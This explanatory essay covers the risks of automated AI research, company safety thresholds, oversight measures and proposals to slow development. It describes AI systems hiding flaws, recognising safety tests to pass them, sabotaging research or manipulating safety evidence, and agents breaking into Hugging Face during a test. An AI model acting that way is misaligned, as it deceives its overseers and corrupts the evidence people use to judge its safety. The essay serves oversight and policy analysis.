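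Automation can also narrow the gap. AI systems leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. Researchers who no longer write code could spend that time on checking, and AI can do some of the checking too. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of them before release.

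That helps against accidental mistakes but is weak evidence about deliberate ones. A system deliberately hiding a flaw would choose the kind that reviewers miss, and a reviewer built from the same model might share its blind spots. Chan and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that reliable oversight by AI systems remains unsolved. They also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, as evidence that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

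The most serious worry is that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could pass this flaw on to a successor it helps to train. Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent but less understood until people lose control. The risk also grows with the number of generations. If each new generation had a 2% chance of a serious flaw that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 6% over three generations and 33% over twenty. Better tests would lower the 2%, but a flawed system that helped to run the tests could raise it.

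In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The incident shows that developers can temporarily lose control of AI agents, but it does not show that such agents would corrupt a successor.

### Fewer checks on power

States, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them is vastly more capable than the rest. Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion would end this balance. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Within a country, rulers have always needed the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse. A government that automated key functions would need fewer of them to cooperate.

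The main reason to expect the balance to survive is that technology spreads. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models lag the best closed ones by about four months, which is a modest lead at today's pace. But if progress became ten times as fast and rivals still needed four months to catch up, the leader would be ahead by what now takes more than three years. The spread of technology would therefore preserve the balance only if copying sped up along with research.

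Secrecy could also slow the copying. In the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, the most common concerns were concentration of power and accelerated progress in secret. In twelve of the interviews, researchers suggested that companies would keep their best research systems to themselves because a public release would help competitors. Others said that companies need revenue too badly to hold a model back. One interviewee expected the US government to step in, saying "the FBI would raid them".

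### How companies define the danger point

The three companies' policies set thresholds that address these concerns. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for what it calls AI self-improvement. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for automated research and development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research.

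| Policy | Threshold | What the company plans to do then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Apply stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
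| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, or AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation | Log and analyse all critical development work, assess its models' alignment, start ambitious security projects and publish an externally reviewed risk report |
| Google DeepMind | Research capabilities that could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" if the company doesn't manage them properly | Apply security measures, and make a safety case before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways |

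A doubling of pace is a more demanding condition than it may appear. Anthropic defines it as two years' worth of progress in one year, which is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so together they improve AI ninefold. Two such years in one would mean an 81-fold improvement. The table extends the example to the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, and assumes that compute still grows only threefold:

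| Pace of AI progress | Total improvement in a year | Improvement that must come from algorithms | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 3-fold | Normal |
| Twice as fast | 81-fold | 27-fold | 3 times normal |
| Five times as fast | About 59,000-fold | About 20,000-fold | 9 times normal |

On these numbers, progress could accelerate enough to pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far slower than OpenAI's threshold requires. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares the pace with 2024, while Anthropic compares it with the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

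A threshold based on observed speed is also triggered late. If progress ran at five times its 2024 pace and OpenAI needed three months to be sure of it, AI would by then have advanced as far as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. Each company therefore also has an earlier indicator. OpenAI and Anthropic look at whether a model could do researchers' jobs. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds below the critical level, so that it has time to react before its next full assessment. It may also use records of how much AI is speeding up its own research. When it assesses weapons risks, the company has to allow for outsiders who might get more out of a model than its own testers do, but it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does to use its models for AI research.

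No published evidence suggests that any company has reached full automation. According to Anthropic's index, Claude still works under human supervision, and as of September 2026 the company had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that a superhuman research scientist would be unlikely to fail. Today's tools are much closer to OpenAI's High level. An assistant that completes well-defined tasks lasting several days might already be as useful as a mid-career engineer to some researchers, though probably not to all.

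Another Anthropic threshold, which could apply sooner, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage important work, whether or not they can automate research. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system might manipulate its successor's training or the evidence developers use to judge its safety. Google DeepMind made a similar change in April 2026, adding a lower "tracked" level for models capable of stealth and aware of their situation.

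### How binding are the thresholds?

OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is the strictest on paper, since it calls for a halt to development. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what these would be. A group of OpenAI's leaders advises on whether safeguards are good enough, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

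OpenAI has already faced this kind of pressure in the framework's cyber-security category. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, after rating earlier models High. The announcement is evidence that the company will publicly report an unwelcome result. It also shows that the judgement may rest on uncertain tests and expert opinion. Research ability is probably harder to test than hacking.

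Google DeepMind requires less before it continues development. When a model reaches a critical level for AI research, the company must show that its safeguards are good enough before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways, but it can keep developing the model without doing so. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

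Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which is much more demanding. Under the recommended industry standard, a developer would have to make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive, could use its models to help cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves were unlikely to cause one. It would also have to consider that AI systems might have manipulated the evidence, because by then they could be doing much of the research behind the safety assessment.

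Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard by itself. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development. The argument is reasonable, but every competing company can make it. If they all do, the public can still learn from a threshold when a developer considers its models dangerous, but has no guarantee that anyone will stop.

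### Would safety research speed up too?

If AI systems can do AI research, they can also do AI safety research, so the automation that creates the problem would also produce part of the solution. In an April 2026 experiment by Anthropic, Claude-based agents far outperformed two researchers on the problem of supervising stronger models. Chan and colleagues count this as a case of AI beating experts at safety research.

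The agents could make such fast progress because their results could be scored. To calculate the score, the researchers had to know how well the strong model would do if they trained it on correct answers. Nobody has those answers in the situation the experiment imitates, where AI systems know more than their supervisors. The agents could therefore improve their methods using a measure that wouldn't exist when people most needed the methods to work. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research, but only on problems where people already have a numerical measure of progress.

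Chan, Padarath and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. Progress on safety may be harder to speed up than progress on capabilities because safety is harder to measure. A computer can confirm that a model's new code runs faster, but a model that behaves well in a safety test may be safe or may have recognised the test. They note that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

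A safety test becomes less useful if unsafe models learn to recognise it. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe and that safe models always pass. If unsafe models pass 20% of the time, only about 2% of the models that pass are unsafe. If they learn to recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, that share rises to about 9%, almost the same as the 10% among all models. The overall pass rate would also rise, from 92% to 99%, so researchers who used it as their score would see an improvement when the models had only become better at hiding their faults.

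Safety research could also speed up and still fall behind. Suppose that automation makes safety research twice as fast and capabilities research four times as fast. Safety researchers would then get only half as much done as before for each step in capabilities. If making each new generation of AI safe takes a fixed amount of work, they would be worse off than before.

Speeding up safety research might also help more than these numbers suggest if one discovery, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals from its weights, worked for every later generation. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part of the future. It can imagine capable and well-aligned models finding solutions that people have missed, or being wise enough to stop development if they can't find any. It can also imagine people failing to build the tools they would need to tell which way development is heading.

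Companies could already collect some of the missing evidence by comparing AI's performance on safety tasks and capability tasks, or by checking whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps the teams that train models. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on either comparison.

### What should outsiders be able to see?

Companies will use their most capable research systems internally first, so an acceleration could begin before anyone outside knows about it. According to Chan and colleagues, the reporting rules in existing laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must report.

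Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures that could fill the gap. They expect no single one to be reliable, because each has weaknesses that the others have to make up for. Some of the measures that bear most directly on oversight are:

| Measure | What people could learn from it | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's oversight catches | Whether the company could detect a system that was trying to subvert its research | It doesn't measure whether AI would attempt sabotage without instructions |
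| Defects in AI-written code and analyses, by amount of human review | Whether review still catches enough errors | The company has to track each output and find its defects |
| Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | A count includes only the attempts that someone detects |
| List of actions that AI may take without human approval | How much authority people have handed over | AI may rarely use some of its permissions |
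| How researchers spend their time | Whether they use the time AI saves for oversight | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Productivity gains reported by safety teams and other teams | Whether safety research is keeping up | People tend to misjudge their own gains |

The measures are easier to interpret together. A rise in known sabotage attempts, for example, could mean that AI systems misbehave more or that the company has become better at detecting sabotage. If the catch rate for staged attempts stayed the same, worse behaviour would be the more likely explanation. More AI involvement in important decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-produced work were also rising.

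OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of this information, including staff productivity and how often people have to intervene in an agent's work. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed levels at which it would limit automation. The companies' safety policies set limits for what a model can do or how fast AI progresses, but not for how little of the work people still review or understand. A laboratory could therefore stop understanding its own research before it crossed any of these limits.

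Publishing everything could help competitors or people who want to evade the safeguards, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Chan and colleagues go further and consider placing independent evaluators inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at nuclear plants. An evaluator on site every day could notice changes that a yearly audit would miss, but long contact with a company could make the evaluator less independent.

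Almost all of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency measures, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. People can support better information without agreeing about how dangerous automated research is.

### Options for slowing down

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare their options before an intelligence explosion, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. They suggest considering rules that limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, and procedures with data centres for pausing particular AI research. Some tests could also be run only on networks with no outside connection. Internationally, they propose sharing incident reports, developing ways to verify agreements, and running war games.

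Anthropic supports having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that society and alignment research can catch up. In June 2026, it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It proposed to help build the systems that would make a pause possible but didn't call for one to begin, so Fortune's (2026) report that the company was "urging an industrywide pause" overstates its position.

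A credible pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic compares this with arms control and considers AI harder to monitor. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Treaties such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles took decades of work on inspection and trust, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.

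Automated research could be even harder to monitor than a large training run. Agents that look for better algorithms on chips a company already owns may give few outward signs, and the chips could be serving customers an hour later. An agreement would therefore probably need inspectors who can check what the chips are running as well as how many there are.

A company can slow its own work in response to a specific problem without an agreement with others. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident and the possible danger of its next model had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Anthropic accepts that one laboratory could pause immediately, but argues that this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which laboratory was ahead.

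### The case against slowing down

A slowdown would delay benefits as well as dangers. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring some advances forward by years or decades, including new medical cures, so people those cures would have saved would die during a long delay. This is a serious harm, but its size depends on how much slowing AI would delay the cures. If a new drug still needs years of trials, pausing AI research for six months may postpone it by six months or hardly at all.

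The objection about rivals is harder to answer. If only careful developers slow down, the least careful ones catch up, and Anthropic concedes that everyone could then be less safe. A lead can improve safety, because a developer that is a year ahead can spend part of that year on testing. But the lead doesn't help if the developer never takes that time because it wants to stay ahead of close rivals.

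Governments could also misuse the power to stop research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. This would worsen the concentration of power the rules were meant to prevent. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that governments acting in haste may also adopt restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Independent evaluators and rules written in advance reduce these dangers somewhat, because they leave officials less freedom to choose a target in an emergency.

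The danger may be overstated. Academics in Field and colleagues' study were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws and institutions to limit what even very capable AI can do. Anthropic also published its warning shortly before a planned stock-market listing, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick saw in the warning "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". A company benefits when people think its products are about to transform the world, though it benefits less from telling regulators that they might have to stop it.

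The companies' commercial motive is a good reason to check their figures but not a reason to think the risk is small, since Hinton and Bengio, who don't work for them, hold similar views. Institutional limits also offer less protection inside an AI company, where managers can give AI systems more authority without asking a hospital, a court or a regulator. Someone who expects AI progress to stay steady has reason to oppose a costly pause, but little reason to oppose better reporting, which would show whether the pace had changed.
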